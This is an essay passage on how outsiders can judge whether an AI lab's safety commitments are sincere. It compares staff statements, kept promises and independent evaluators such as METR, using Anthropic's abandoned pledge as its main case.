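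The opposing view is that only kept commitments and independent checks count. Neely (2026), a former lawyer, argues in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that either an evaluator or a court eventually tests a company's claims, and that the evaluator is cheaper. Jackson goes further, arguing that a private company shouldn't decide whether its own model is safe to release, however good its intentions. On that view, a lab's sincerity matters less than having a regulator that can block a release.

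Anthropic's pledge supports the second view when staff statements are reassuring. The employees who said that the policy bound them to a mast had inside knowledge and were presumably honest, but the pledge lasted less than two and a half years. They could report what they and their colleagues believed, but not what leadership would do once keeping the pledge seemed to hurt the company. Critical statements are more credible, because employees who make them can lose money, friends and future jobs.

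But kept commitments can mislead too. A lab that keeps ten easy promises has a better record than one that keeps seven out of ten hard ones. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched some ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report, which were two of its published safety goals. That shows the company was following its plan, but it could have done both without giving up any sales. Independent checks also have limits. METR can now publish its assessments of Anthropic without the company's approval, but Anthropic still decides what falls into the categories it may redact.

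When a commitment is hard to keep and a lab could get out of it, the lab's conduct is better evidence of its sincerity than staff statements are. Such occasions are rare. Between them, critical statements from staff are useful mainly for showing which commitment is at risk. If an engineer says that leadership treats a test schedule as negotiable, outsiders can watch whether the lab follows that schedule before its next big release.
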